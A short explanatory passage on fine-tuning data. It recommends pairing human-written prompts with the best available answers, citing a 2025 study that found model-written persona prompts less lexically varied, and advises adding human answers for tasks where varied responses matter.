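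A developer can also keep the human prompts and replace all the answers with model-written ones. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) compared human-written prompts from Dolly and another dataset with prompts that models wrote as many different personas. The model-written prompts were less varied on every measure. Keeping human prompts therefore preserves variety in the prompts the model learns from, without lowering answer quality. It doesn't preserve variety among answers to the same prompt, though taking answers from several models helps somewhat.

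For most tasks, human prompts with the best available answers are a sensible default. Human answers are most worth adding for tasks where users benefit from varied responses, such as stories, names or advice on matters of taste. For a math problem with one correct result, the developer loses little if every answer is the same. Human data mostly affects outputs of the same kind, so the added answers should come from the tasks where variety matters. The developer should measure variety and quality on those tasks with and without the added answers.
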